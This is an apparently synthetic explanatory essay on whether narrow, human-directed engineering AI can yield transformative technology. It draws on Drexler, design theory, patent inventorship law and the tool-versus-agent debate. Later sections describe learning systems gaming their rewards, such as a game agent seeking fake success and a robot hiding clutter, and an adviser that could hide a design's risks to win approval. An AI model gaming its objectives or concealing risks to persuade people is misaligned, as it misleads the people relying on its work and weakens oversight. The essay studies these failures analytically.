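# Can Narrow Engineering AI Produce Transformative Technology Without Autonomous Invention?

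## The question and its terms

Engineers now use artificial intelligence (AI) for a good deal of design work, and forecasters disagree about what this use of AI can achieve. Some think AI that only designs to requirements people set could be enough to produce technologies as transformative as fusion power or molecular manufacturing, a way of building products molecule by molecule with atomic precision. Others expect such technologies to require AI that comes up with concepts and chooses problems itself.

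The American engineer K. Eric Drexler gave an early statement of the optimistic view in chapter 5 of *Engines of Creation* (1986), which introduced molecular manufacturing to general readers. Drexler separated "technical AI", which does engineering, from "social AI", which can deal with people much as people deal with each other. Social AI is roughly what is measured by the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Drexler expected automated engineering to be the easier of the two. This is a natural expectation, since a program can work out whether a gear train will carry its load without knowing anything about how people behave. He imagined a human engineer proposing goals, the machine returning solutions, and the engineer sorting among them. He took some encouragement from EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist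 Douglas Lenat.

In the same chapter, Drexler expected that software would in time produce new designs without human help, so he saw the engineer sorting through a machine's proposals as an intermediate stage. In the anniversary edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) noted that computer power had grown 10,000-fold and had made larger and more accurate molecular modelling possible, while revolutionary advances in machine intelligence "continued to await new ideas". It is still disputed whether the intermediate stage, in which people set the goals, could by itself deliver the technologies he had in mind.

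### Who supplies what

In any engineering project, someone or something must supply a need, a set of requirements, a working principle, a detailed design, and a judgement of the result.

Suppose a village stands 40 metres above its spring, and people there spend their mornings carrying water. Somebody has to notice this need and decide that it deserves an engineer's time. Deciding which need or question is worth working on is *problem selection*. A *requirement* is a stated condition that a design must meet, such as an output, a cost, a tolerance or a safety limit. Here the requirements might be two litres a second at the top of the hill, from a motor that draws no more than 1.2 kilowatts, at a price the village can afford. Lifting the water takes about 785 watts (2 kilograms a second × 9.81 × 40 metres), so the limit on the motor requires an overall efficiency of at least 65%.

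Several working principles could be used to raise the water to the village. A spinning impeller can raise the water's pressure by flinging it outward, or a piston can push it. If the stream runs on downhill from the spring, a hydraulic ram can use the momentum of the falling water to drive a small part of it up to the village without a motor. Once someone has chosen the impeller, they still have to do the detailed design, which covers the number of blades and their angles, the diameter, the clearances, the bearings and the metal.

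Judging the result means checking the design against the requirements and judging the requirements themselves. An *evaluator* is anything that scores a candidate design, such as a calculation, a simulator, a proof checker or a physical test. It can establish that the pump delivers the required two litres a second. But the pump may meet every stated condition and still fail the village, because the motor keeps everyone awake or the spring runs dry in August. A person who complains about this is in effect judging the requirements.

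*Narrow engineering AI* means AI that people use to find, refine or check designs that meet requirements they have set. In the village, it would take over choosing the blade angles and clearances, and much of the scoring. It could also choose the working principle, if that principle is in the *design space*, the set of all designs that the chosen form of description can express. If an engineer describes a pump by its diameter, blade count and blade angle, the program can search millions of pumps, but none of them will be a hydraulic ram. If the engineer adds the ram to the description, the program can find it by searching, as it does any other design.

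A *conceptual invention* is a working principle, or a way of describing the problem, that was not in the design space at the start. A machine would make one if it came up with the ram when its users had described only impellers. It would still be doing narrow engineering, because people had set the requirements and would judge the result. The machine leaves that narrow role when it starts to set its own requirements. In *autonomous invention*, a machine makes a conceptual invention and also chooses the problem and judges the result on its own.

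| What someone must supply | In the village | Under narrow engineering AI | Under autonomous invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Water at the top of the hill | People | Machine |
| Requirements | Two litres a second, 1.2 kilowatts, an affordable price | People | Machine |
| Working principle | Impeller, piston or ram | People, or the machine at their request | Machine |
| Detailed design | Blades, clearances, materials | Machine, wholly or in part | Machine |
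| Judgement of the result | Whether the village is better off | People, with the machine's checks to help them | Machine |

The row for the working principle is the hardest to apply, because whether a principle is new to the design space depends on how someone described that space. The test gives a clear answer only if they wrote the description down beforehand, as with the three impeller dimensions. A language model that works in ordinary prose can describe almost any device that a person can, so almost nothing is strictly outside its design space. A claim of conceptual invention then has to rest on something else, such as whether anyone had proposed the principle before.

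### Narrow in role, narrow in ability

"Narrow" in these definitions describes a job, while the older usage describes a model that can do only one kind of thing. R&D World's *When AI does the inventing, the patent system doesn't want to know* gives a good example of each. In 2020, researchers at MIT used a deep neural network to screen a large catalogue of molecules and found that halicin, a compound first developed as a possible treatment for diabetes, kills drug-resistant bacteria. The network could only score molecules, and it closely matches Drexler's description of technical AI.

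In the contrasting case, the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and OpenAI connected GPT-5, a general language model, to a robotic laboratory in Boston and published a preprint about the work in February 2026. Over six months the model designed and ran more than 36,000 experiments in protein synthesis and brought the cost 40% below the previous benchmark. In that laboratory GPT-5 was an *agent*, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and tools. Despite its general abilities, it was also narrow engineering AI there, and not an autonomous inventor, because people had fixed the goal.

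The model's own contribution there is less clear than the headline figure suggests. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, told R&D World that people improved the quality of the reagents, made judgement calls that the model could not, and decided when to let it read a state-of-the-art preprint. Before it had that preprint or internet access, GPT-5 had proposed the reagent substitution that proved central to the saving. Yet Michael Jewett, whose Stanford laboratory had set the benchmark, called the final recipe "broadly similar" to his own. Finding a good mixture independently is real design work, but it is weak evidence of conceptual invention, because a new recipe for mixing reagents is a variation on other mixtures.

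The difference between role and ability matters more in 2026 than it did five years earlier. The legal scholar Dan Burk (2021), in *AI Patents and the Self-Assembling Machine*, saw "no serious prospect" of machines with general cognitive abilities, and held that machine learning systems find only what people design them to find. A reader could infer the limits of the halicin network's role from the limits of the network itself. But the people who write a general model's instructions and control its access set the limits of its role, and they can quickly widen it without any advance in the technology. So a project in which an AI system did only bounded engineering is decent evidence of what bounded engineering can achieve, but poor evidence that the system could do nothing else. Drexler's later work on AI services also depends on bounded roles of this kind.

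### Where patent offices draw the line

Patent offices have to decide who invented a thing because the right to a patent starts with the inventor. American judges have developed a detailed test based on "conception". *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), the current rule of the United States Patent and Trademark Office, defines conception as forming in the mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention", wording that dates from an 1890 treatise. The inventor must have a particular solution in mind, "not just a general goal or research plan", and it must be clear enough that a person of ordinary skill could build the invention without extensive research or experiment.

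Applied to the five parts, this means that inventing is coming up with the working principle and as much of the detailed design as is needed to make that principle definite. Suppose nobody had ever built a hydraulic ram. The villager who asks for two litres a second would not be its inventor, and neither would the machinist who later cuts the metal. The inventor would be whoever realises that the falling stream could lift the water and can describe the valves needed to do it. The patent examiners' manual, which the firm BlueIron IP reproduces on its website, cites a 1982 ruling that a person who suggests a result, but not the means of accomplishing it, is not a co-inventor.

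The USPTO applies this test unchanged to AI-assisted inventions. It treats AI systems, like laboratory equipment and research databases, as tools of the person who conceived the invention, even though they may "generate ideas." Its February 2024 guidance had borrowed the factors judges use to decide whether several people are joint inventors, such as whether a contribution was significant in quality. The office withdrew all of that guidance in November 2025, reasoning that a machine is not a person and so cannot be a joint inventor. When a lone inventor uses AI, examiners now ask only whether that person conceived the claimed invention, without weighing the person's contribution against the machine's. Crowell & Moring's *AI And Inventorship In The U.S* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, treats the revised guidance as still in force.

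Mondaq's *When AI Generates The Idea* describes a hard case. An engineer asks an AI system how to charge a battery more efficiently without generating more heat. The system proposes a novel architecture, and the engineer sees its value and has a team build it. The engineer supplied the need, the requirement and the judgement, but the working principle came from the system. The article tentatively concludes that the engineer may still count as the inventor. Crowell & Moring are more cautious. They say that someone who gives an AI tool a broad objective and adopts its solution should not assume that operating the tool makes them an inventor, though neither prompting nor accepting an output settles the matter by itself.

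Burk thinks the law already had an answer in biotechnology. Laboratories make certain antibodies by fusing antibody-producing cells with cancer cells. Nobody can foresee which antibody a given fusion will secrete, so researchers make hundreds of fusions and look for a useful antibody. Courts treat the person who recognises it as having conceived the invention at that moment, and nobody has proposed the cell as co-inventor. Burk applies the same reasoning to the output of a machine learning system. His analogy is persuasive about ownership but less helpful in describing how the work was done, because the AI system in the battery example, unlike a cell, answers a stated problem with a reasoned proposal. If courts follow him, a person can become the legal inventor just by recognising which output is useful. The USPTO did not address the doctrine in its 2025 guidance.

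The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to have an AI system legally recognized as an inventor. He filed patent applications in many countries for two inventions, a food container with a fractal surface and a flashing emergency light. He named his AI system DABUS as the sole inventor and maintained that he had contributed nothing to the conception. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the leading American decision, the Federal Circuit held that "individual" in the Patent Act means a human being, and declined to "ponder these metaphysical matters" about the nature of invention. In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), Lord Kitchin of the UK Supreme Court held that an inventor must be a natural person. He added that the outcome "might well have been different" if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor himself and to have used DABUS as a highly sophisticated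 tool.

R&D World reports that other countries have worked around the problem. South Africa granted a patent without substantive examination. A German court accepted an application that lists Thaler as the person who "prompted" DABUS to create the invention, a description he rejects. A Swiss court came close to Burk's position in June 2025, when it indicated that an application can go ahead if it names a person who, for instance, supplied training data, shaped the processing and recognised the output as patentable.

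The DABUS cases settle who may hold a title. They don't establish that a machine has invented something, or that none can, though people sometimes cite them as proof of one or the other. The UK Supreme Court pointed out that nobody had investigated whether DABUS created the container and the light, and in the American case the patent office did not contest Thaler's account, so the judges assumed it was true. The decisions also limit what anyone can learn from patent records. Where inventors must be human and applicants risk refusal if they name a machine, the register will show only human inventors, however the work is divided.

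### One forecast, three questions

Drexler's picture of the engineer and the machine bundles together three questions that can have different answers.

Whether narrow engineering AI can do the design depends on search and evaluators. Objects that people have built and tested already provide part of the answer, but success in designing proteins may not carry over to power stations, where a single test can be very expensive.

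How much human invention the AI needs depends on the upper rows of the table, especially the working principle. A field might need one new principle from a person, followed by decades of design work that AI could shorten to a few years. Or it might need a new human idea at every obstacle, in which case faster design would mostly bring engineers to the next obstacle sooner. General models that propose principles on request make the amount harder to estimate, because they could supply some of the missing ideas without choosing the problem.

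A *transformative technology* is one whose effect on production or human life is comparable to that of steam power or electricity. A 40% cut in the cost of protein synthesis is welcome but falls far short of that. Drexler projected a 10-kilogram factory that could make its own weight in atomically precise products within hours, including material that converts sunlight to electricity and costs about one cent per square metre. Such a factory would plainly qualify if anyone built it. But a design that meets every requirement on paper can still change nothing for years because it lacks materials, money, permits or customers, and better design removes only some of those obstacles.

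## Theory of design: searching for something that meets a specification

Whether narrow engineering AI can do the design depends partly on what designing is. If it is a search through possible designs for one that meets a *specification*, the full list of requirements, then people need only supply the list and a good enough program can find the design. Design theorists have disagreed for more than fifty years about whether designing is such a search.

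The classic case for design as search is *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) by Herbert Simon, an American economist and one of the founders of AI. Simon wanted engineering schools to teach design as a science, with methods that a person could write down and a computer could run. He counted as a designer anyone who plans a way of "changing existing situations into preferred ones". Huppatz (2015) notes in *Revisiting Herbert Simon's 'Science of Design'* that the book appealed to theorists who wanted design to have the status of a science and "designer" to be defined as broadly as possible. Simon's definition covers both the engineer who sizes the village's pump and the villagers who meet and decide they want one. But his formal methods help mainly with the engineer's part, after someone has said which situation they prefer.

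### Design as an optimisation problem

Let x stand for a candidate design and X for the design space. The problem is then to

find x in X that maximises f(x), subject to g₁(x) ≤ 0, g₂(x) ≤ 0, …, gₙ(x) ≤ 0.

Here f(x) measures how good the design is. Each g represents one requirement and is zero or less when the design meets it. For the village pump, x lists the diameter, the blade count and the blade angle. The need for two litres a second becomes 2 − flow(x) ≤ 0, and the limit on the motor becomes power(x) − 1.2 ≤ 0. If the villagers want the cheapest pump that does the job, f(x) is minus the price. Under narrow engineering AI, people are responsible for f and the g's, and the machine searches for x.

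Simon's own example was choosing a diet. The quantities of each food make up x, the nutritional standards are the constraints, and the aim is to spend as little as possible. The foods' costs and nutrients add up, so a standard method called linear programming finds the cheapest diet outright.

Most engineering problems have no such method, so engineers fall back on *generate-and-test*. A generator proposes a candidate, an evaluator works out f and every g, and the program keeps the candidate, discards it, or uses its score to decide what to propose next. With 50 possible diameters, 8 blade counts and 60 angles, there are 24,000 possible pumps, and a simulator that takes one second per pump can test them all in under seven hours. If the engineer adds ten more dimensions, such as clearances and the curve of the casing, with 20 values for each, the same simulator would need nearly eight billion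 years to test every combination.

Simon showed how a search can escape this explosion. He imagined a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each. A thief who tries combinations blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief needs about 500. An evaluator that gives partial credit guides a search in the same way. Evolutionary algorithms, which vary the best designs so far, and gradient methods, which follow the slope of the score uphill, both depend on partial credit. Neither helps much when a design either works completely or fails with no hint of why.

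This picture is appealing because checking a solution can be much easier than finding it. Anyone can confirm that a combination opens a safe by trying it once, however long it took to find. In computer science, the precise version of this idea is the P versus NP problem, which is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Most computer scientists expect that it can't, though nobody has proved it. If designs are also much easier to check than to find, it is practical for a machine to generate a huge number of poor candidates, because rejecting each one takes little work.

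The asymmetry has limits. One evaluation is enough to show that a pump meets its requirements, but showing that no better pump exists may mean ruling out all the others. Simon's answer was to accept a design that is good enough, which he called *satisficing*. Checking can also be slow for physical reasons. It takes thirty years to test directly whether a bearing will last thirty years, so engineers who need an answer sooner have to rely on an accelerated test or a calculation.

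### How good the evaluator has to be

Suppose a generator has produced 1,000,000 candidates, of which 10 would work in practice. A simulator that passes 99% of good designs will let through about 10 of these. Its usefulness then depends almost entirely on how often it passes a bad design.

| Share of bad designs that the simulator passes | Bad designs that pass | Share of passing designs that work |
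|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 10,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| 0.01% | About 100 | About 1 in 11 |
| 0.001% | About 10 | About half |
| 0.0001% | About 1 | About 10 in 11 |

Let r be the share of candidates that work, s the share of good designs that pass, and e the share of bad designs that pass. The share of passing designs that work is rs / (rs + (1 − r)e). When good designs are rare, this share reaches one half only if e falls to about r. Even a simulator that passes only one bad design in a thousand falls far short of that here, because good designs are a hundred times rarer than its mistakes.

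Generating more candidates of the same quality does not change the share of passing designs that work. Ten million would contain 100 good designs and yield about 10,000 false passes. Making the simulator pass every good design, instead of 99% of them, also changes almost nothing. A second check can help a great deal. If the first simulator passes 0.1% of bad designs and a second passes 1% of those, together they pass 0.001%, and the share that works rises from about 1 in 100 to about half. This holds only if the two make their mistakes independently, because two simulators built on the same wrong assumption about friction will pass the same bad pumps.

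A poor ratio of successes to failures matters more when physical trials are expensive. GPT-5's robotic laboratory averaged about 200 experiments a day, so a hundred trials for each success would take half a day. Building even one failed power station for each successful one could be ruinous. The quality of simulation in a field may therefore limit what a machine designer can do there, and equally clever search programs can get very different results in different fields.

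### Requirements that people discover as they design

All of this assumes that f and the g's are known. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel, a design theorist, and Melvin Webber, an urban planner, argued that for many important problems nobody can specify them in advance. They called such problems "wicked" and contrasted them with "tame" ones, such as a chess problem or an equation. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because what a planner needs to know depends on which solution the planner has in mind. It has no stopping rule, so planners stop when they run out of time or money. Every attempt also has lasting effects, since a city can't build a motorway to see how it works and then easily undo it.

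Rittel and Webber were writing about social policy, and they thought the problems engineers had usually worked on were mostly tame. Their argument, as they meant it, therefore doesn't apply to much of engineering. It does apply when neighbours, owners and regulators have a stake in a machine, as with the village pump whose motor kept everyone awake.

Evidence from product design suggests that requirements change even in modest projects. Dorst and Cross (2001), in *Creativity in the design process*, gave nine experienced industrial designers two and a half hours each to design a litter disposal system for a new Dutch train. The designers thought aloud on camera and asked for information when they wanted it. None of them treated the brief as fixed. Twenty-six minutes in, one designer proposed replacing the bins with a hole in the floor, then asked whether that was outside the assignment. He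 realised that the train's toilets already worked this way, was shocked to learn that they emptied onto the rails, and decided to change that too. He began to sketch a container that would suck in the litter and compress it, and asked to talk to the railway about his reading of the brief.

Another designer widened the job from a bin to a whole system, including how the litter leaves the train. He later cut it back, and dropped an idea for building the bin into the seat because time was short. Five design teachers who also practised as designers marked the results. They gave the first designer the highest mark for creativity and the second the highest overall mark.

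Dorst and Cross call this the *co-evolution* of problem and solution, a model they took from earlier computational work by Mary Lou Maher and colleagues. A designer notices some structure in the problem and uses it to sketch part of a solution. The sketch changes how the designer sees the problem, and the cycle repeats until problem and solution fit. In the notation above, a provisional x leads the designer to rewrite the g's, which calls for a new x. Their study was small, with one brief in a laboratory, but *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* found similar episodes occurring regularly in team-based practice, often at the team leader's prompting.

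*Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* (Zeng, 2026) makes a similar argument. Zeng holds that in creative situations the problem, the relevant knowledge and the desired outcome are all unstable at the start, so nobody can proceed "by simple optimization within a predefined space". A designer has to decide what part of the situation to consider, find what is wrong there, change something, watch the consequences, and redraw the boundary of the problem before the next attempt.

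These accounts are convincing as descriptions of design but weaker as objections to narrow engineering AI, because optimisation can be one step in the cycle. People state the requirements, the machine returns designs, people see what they forgot and amend the list, and the machine searches again. Drexler's engineer would have worked in roughly this way. This division of work is compatible with Zeng's account, in which people may assign a machine's goals from outside. If software cuts each round from a month to a day, people may even discover their requirements faster than before.

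Faster design helps people discover requirements sooner only if a drawing or simulation can reveal them. The villagers will see at once that a proposed pump blocks the path, but they may not learn until August that the spring runs dry. Other requirements emerge only through years of operation, and faster design does little to reveal those sooner.

A language model can reduce the number of surprises by identifying what the villagers' brief leaves out. It could raise noise, dry seasons, spare parts and who will pay for repairs, because people have written about many failed pumps. If the villagers decide which of these to adopt, they are still setting the requirements and the machine is still in its narrow role. But someone who accepts forty proposed requirements without reading them has left more of that decision to the machine than the definition suggests. A model that draws on past failures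 is least helpful with a technology that nobody has operated.

The train study gives another reason to doubt that reframing always needs a rare human talent. The designers' information sheets mentioned, in separate places, that newspapers made up 40% of the bins' contents, that passengers left them on the luggage racks, that cleaners complained about them, and that the railway wanted to recycle. All nine designers concluded that the train should collect newspapers separately, and all nine thought the idea was original. So had all 21 students who attempted the same brief in an earlier study. Dorst and Cross suggest that certain information in a problem may prompt similar ideas in different people. Since all thirty people reached the same idea from the same four facts, a program with those facts might well reach it too. The hole in the floor is different, because it came from one designer who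 was looking for a way to enlarge the job.

### What the description leaves out

An optimiser can only return an x in X, and whoever describes the design space decides what X contains. Most writers describe this limit in terms taken from the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Her *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) distinguishes three forms of creativity. *Combinational* creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways. *Exploratory* creativity finds new things within a *conceptual space*, an existing style of thinking with its own rules. *Transformational* creativity changes the rules themselves, so that people can have ideas they could not have had before. Boden's essay for the National Humanities Center, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), describes these transformations as the deepest cases of creativity.

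A program that finds a better blade angle is exploring the design space, while one that makes a conceptual invention, such as the unlisted ram, has transformed it. The objection is that transformative technologies may depend on transforming the space, and that search, by its construction, can only explore it.

The line between exploration and transformation is less firm than it looks. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) gives relativity and non-Euclidean geometry as examples of transformation, and a famous move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as an example of exploration. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, reprints an account of that move by David Silver of DeepMind, which built AlphaGo. Go players learn from an early age to play a "shoulder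 hit" on the third or fourth line of the board. AlphaGo played one on the fifth line in move 37 of the second game, and some players thought the operator had made a mistake. The move helped to win the game, and Go players now study the idea.

AlphaGo's move was exploratory with respect to the rules of Go, because it broke none of them. But it was outside the space of moves that strong players would consider, so for them it was something like a transformation. Both descriptions are right because one refers to the space of legal moves and the other to the space of moves players would consider. Much of what limits a human designer is also convention, so a program that searches all the possibilities the rules allow can find designs that people would overlook because of convention, without inventing new rules.

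An engineer can therefore widen the search space X by letting the program search over arbitrary shapes instead of three impeller dimensions, or over program code, which can describe any mechanism a computer can represent. Natural language can describe even more, but less precisely. X then includes the ram from the start, so nobody has to think of it before the search.

Widening the search space can make good designs rarer, so that a smaller share of the designs that pass evaluation will work. Suppose that good designs fall from 1 in 100,000 candidates to 1 in a billion, because most of the added candidates are bad. By the earlier formula, if a simulator passes only 0.001% of bad designs, about half of the designs it passes in the narrow space will work, but only about 1 in 10,000 in the wide one. A designer who widens the space therefore needs a much better evaluator, or a generator that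 avoids most of the bad designs. Language models can help with generation, since they propose things that a person might plausibly write rather than nonsense.

The evaluator also has to be able to score new kinds of design. A proof checker can handle any proof written in its formal language, and a programmer can run tests on any program, so engineers can widen the search in mathematics and software without rebuilding the evaluator. But a simulator that models only rotating impellers can't evaluate a hydraulic ram. It will return an error or, worse, a meaningless score. To widen a hardware search, engineers may need to simulate the physics from more basic principles, which usually takes far more computation.

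*Universe of Thoughts* (2025) proposes a method by which a language model changes the space on purpose. It separates a problem P into requirements H that must stay as they are and assumptions R that the model may alter. An ordinary search draws a solution s given all three, which the paper writes as p(s | P, H, R). A transformational search has two stages:

p(R′ | P, H, R), followed by p(s | P, H, R′).

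The model proposes a different set of assumptions, R′, then looks for solutions under it. The method keeps a change only if it preserves the original task and its main difficulty and allows meaningfully different solutions. For the village, the two litres a second would belong in H. The belief that only a motor can lift water uphill would belong in R, and once the model drops that belief, it can consider the ram. A machine that worked this way could supply a new principle while people kept control of the requirements.

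The weak point is that someone must first do the sorting into H and R. The railway's brief asked for a litter disposal system, and a cautious client might have put "has bins" among the fixed requirements without noticing that it was an assumption. The model would then never have reached the hole in the floor. Putting less in H gives the model more freedom, but also more room to solve a problem that nobody has.

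Unless its operators cut off the unlikely options, a language model gives some probability, often tiny, to every sequence of words, including one that describes a principle nobody has thought of. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a language model is a probabilistic model of human language and samples from within it, so even an agent free to invent its own actions will fill gaps in a space and not transform it. This argument can show that descriptions of new principles may be very rare, but not that they are impossible. How much their rarity matters depends again on the evaluator, which might pick one good proposal out of a million if checking is reliable and takes few resources, but will otherwise miss it.

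Training can also make a program more likely to find solutions that people have not tried. Dharna and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, favours whatever earns a high score, even if no person has ever done it. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned only by playing against itself, rediscovered the standard corner sequences that players had refined over many centuries, then later replaced some of them with its own. However, Go has an unusually good evaluator, because the rules determine who has won.

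Boden herself held that AI can model all three kinds of creativity. This is hard to settle by experiment, partly because nobody can say exactly what a general model's old space was. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) calls transformational creativity understudied, and *On the Creativity of AI Agents* says that testing for it may be an unsolvable problem. An engineer with a working pump has less reason to care whether its design counts as transformational. Novelty is also not worth much by itself. In the train study, the design with the second-highest mark for creativity got the lowest mark overall.

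### Meeting the letter of the specification

Besides missing good designs, a search can find a bad one that scores well because of a flaw in the scoring. Dharna and colleagues collect 26 cases of surprising behaviour by learning systems, many of them of this type. In one, a program playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations within the game that made it appear to have succeeded. They also imagine a cleaning robot, rewarded for minimising visible clutter, that might learn to hide things under tables and in the wrong cupboards. They think the same optimisation produces both breakthroughs and exploits, because neither has to resemble anything a person would have done.

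Two different faults can cause this, and they call for different remedies. The first is that the evaluator is wrong about the world. Suppose a pump simulator ignores cavitation, the formation of vapour bubbles where the water pressure drops very low, which reduces a pump's performance and pits its blades. Small, fast impellers are cheap but prone to cavitation, so a program that minimises price will move steadily towards the designs about which the simulator is most wrong. The simulator might be right about almost all pumps sampled at random, but the program doesn't sample at random, so the error rate among the designs it selects can be far higher than the table above would suggest.

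Choosing the pump with the best simulated efficiency favors designs that the simulator overestimates, even if it has no particular blind spot. Suppose the candidates' true efficiencies average 60%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the simulator's errors have the same spread. If both are normally distributed and independent, half of any apparent advantage over the average pump is error on average. A pump with a simulated efficiency of 72% will then have an expected true efficiency of 66%, just above the 65% the village needs. If the errors have a standard deviation of 6 points, only a fifth of the advantage is real on average, and the expected efficiency is 62.4%. The winner of a large search usually has both a good design and an error in its favor, and a wider search makes a large favorable error more likely.

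Engineers can guard against errors in the evaluator by checking designs against something the optimiser has not been able to exploit. They can build and test a few of the best candidates, run a second simulator that rests on different assumptions, or require a margin above the specification to allow for error. They can then use the physical test results to improve the simulator for the next round. This is ordinary engineering practice, although prototypes are expensive in some fields.

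The other fault is in the requirements, as with the pump that met every stated condition but was too loud to live with. More accurate simulation won't help, because the simulator wasn't wrong. Someone has to notice the omission and add a limit on noise. Dharna and colleagues recommend well-scoped objectives, rigorous verification and human judgement. Human judgement is what helps with this fault, because verification tests a design only against the stated requirements. They warn that such gaps become alarming in safety-critical uses, such as controlling fusion reactors.

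Human reviewers can also miss problems. A person can easily tell that a pump is too loud once it is running, but a dangerous property in a design with a million parts is much harder to spot. This is particularly true if the optimiser arrived at an arrangement that no engineer would have chosen, because reviewers have never seen one like it fail.

### What remains if the evaluator is good

Suppose engineers had an evaluator that was right about every design in the space, for every stated requirement, and fast enough to run as often as the search needed. No design would pass because of simulator error, and the winning designs would not have scores inflated by lucky errors. Most of the objection from description would become a question of how much computing the search needs, because engineers could widen the space and rely on the evaluator to reject bad designs. The objection would still apply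 where a new principle falls outside what the evaluator can score. Someone would then have to extend both the evaluator and the description, and a general model might do both at a person's request.

The objection that people discover requirements as they go would still apply almost in full, and a pump could still meet a bad specification perfectly. But this is a reason to keep people involved, and it gives little support to the view that transformative technology needs autonomous invention. A machine that chose its own problems would also have to learn that the spring runs dry, and it would be no more entitled than the villagers to decide how much noise is too much. Whether many rounds of revision need an agent that can plan over long periods is a separate question, which depends on how well people can divide the work into steps.

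The formal argument shows that bounded search can in principle produce a design of any importance, since nothing in f, g or X limits how much the result might change the world. It doesn't show how often real problems meet its conditions, which are fairly stable requirements and an accurate, affordable evaluator. Designing a protein to bind to a known target comes close to meeting them, but designing a power station that must run for decades, cover its costs and satisfy a regulator is much further from doing so.

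## Arguments about whether hard design needs an autonomous agent

Someone has to set up a search before it can find a good design. A large engineering project needs thousands of searches, calculations and tests, many of which nobody foresees at the start, so someone has to keep deciding what to do next. AI researchers have argued since at least 2012 about whether people can continue to make those decisions while AI does one task at a time, or whether an AI system that is good at hard design will end up directing the project itself.

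Much of the confusion comes from using the word "agent" for two kinds of system. GPT-5 was a *task-bound agent* in Ginkgo's laboratory, because people had fixed its goal and the job had an end. Most arguments about danger concern an *open-ended agent*, which pursues its own aims in the wider world over long periods. Autonomous invention would need something closer to an open-ended agent, because the machine would choose the problem as well as solve it.

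### Dividing the work

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for AI without agency in a critique of the Singularity Institute, the AI safety organisation that Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage. Karnofsky described two programs that both start by calculating the action A that would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The "tool" then reports A to the user, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives, while the "agent" carries A out. Google Maps is a tool in this sense, because it scores the possible routes and shows the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate calculating from acting in most or all modern software, so he expected very capable AI to work as a tool too.

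This is convincing about the reporting but barely addresses the calculation. Google Maps can find the best route because it already has a map of the roads and a fairly good way to predict traffic, but the designer of a new kind of machine may have no equivalent of either. According to a comment under the same post, Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had debated the idea with Karnofsky, thought the scheme's prediction function made it too easy to gloss over details.

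Karnofsky did have an answer for missing data. A tool can report that more data would help and suggest how to collect it, and people can decide whether to do so. Over time they can stop reviewing the kinds of request that have proved reliable, though each review they drop makes the tool a little more like an agent.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) applied a similar idea to all research and development. He proposed that advanced AI could be "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a particular task, including building new services. Sotala (2020) included a definition of a service in an entry for the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Under this definition, a service delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Expert translation counts as a service, even though a translator may need to know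 a lot about history and engineering.

In Drexler's example of a design service, one program talks with the client and turns words and sketches into an informal concept. Another turns the concept into a formal specification, and consults the client again as the objectives become clearer. The core of the system then generates and tests designs, and keeps useful ones in a library for later projects. Other programs screen the results and compare them with competing designs, and experience with the finished product is used to improve the next version. Drexler points out that human engineers organise their work in much the same way. An open-ended agent would have to do all the same tasks, but they would be hidden from view.

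His argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A hard project divides into tasks with bounded goals, resources and time, and working out what the next tasks should be is itself one of them.
2. AI services can do each of these tasks about as well as an open-ended agent could.
3. People, with help from AI, can set the goals and choose among the results without slowing the work too much.
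4. Therefore AI can do hard design without any open-ended agent.

Drexler applies this argument to curing cancer, which some writers had treated as a single vast goal for one machine. Biomedical research consists of many different jobs, such as developing techniques, modelling cells, running experiments, comparing proposals and allocating money. He sees no technical advantage in giving them all to one agent, and says that much better physical tools, such as those from molecular engineering, would not change this.

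Drexler writes that "AGI agents offer no compelling value", where AGI is artificial general intelligence. This claim does not extend to task-bound agents, which he counts among the products that services can supply. He also admits that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, that good services would make open-ended agents easier to build, and that people will probably build them unless someone actively prevents it.

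The argument's weak point is the premise that working out the next tasks is just another task. Suppose one service decides what to do next, a second does it, and a short program passes messages between them until the project is finished. Together they behave much like an agent, even if neither service would on its own. Drexler accepts that some combinations of services could behave in unexpected ways, and he relies on developers to notice and avoid them. Much therefore depends on whether people still review what passes between the services.

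### Advice without persuasion

Reviewing a machine's proposals helps only if the machine is not trying to get them approved. Drexler suggests a way to remove that incentive. Let V(a) be the value of the outcome if people follow advice a, V₀ the value if they ignore it, and p the probability that they follow it. An adviser that developers optimise for results will maximise

p × V(a) + (1 − p) × V₀.

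Whenever V(a) is greater than V₀, the adviser can raise this score by raising p, and hiding a design's risks might raise p as effectively as improving the design. If developers optimise the advice for V(a) alone, the score no longer depends on p, so persuading the client does not raise it. The adviser can then set out several options with their costs, benefits and risks, and leave the choice to the client.

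Developers often can't measure V(a) directly, so they ask people to rate the advice instead. Training an adviser on those ratings teaches it to please the raters. Drexler warns that competition between developers could favour systems whose advice is appealing but harmful. The method works best where a physical test can replace the ratings, as it can for a pump.

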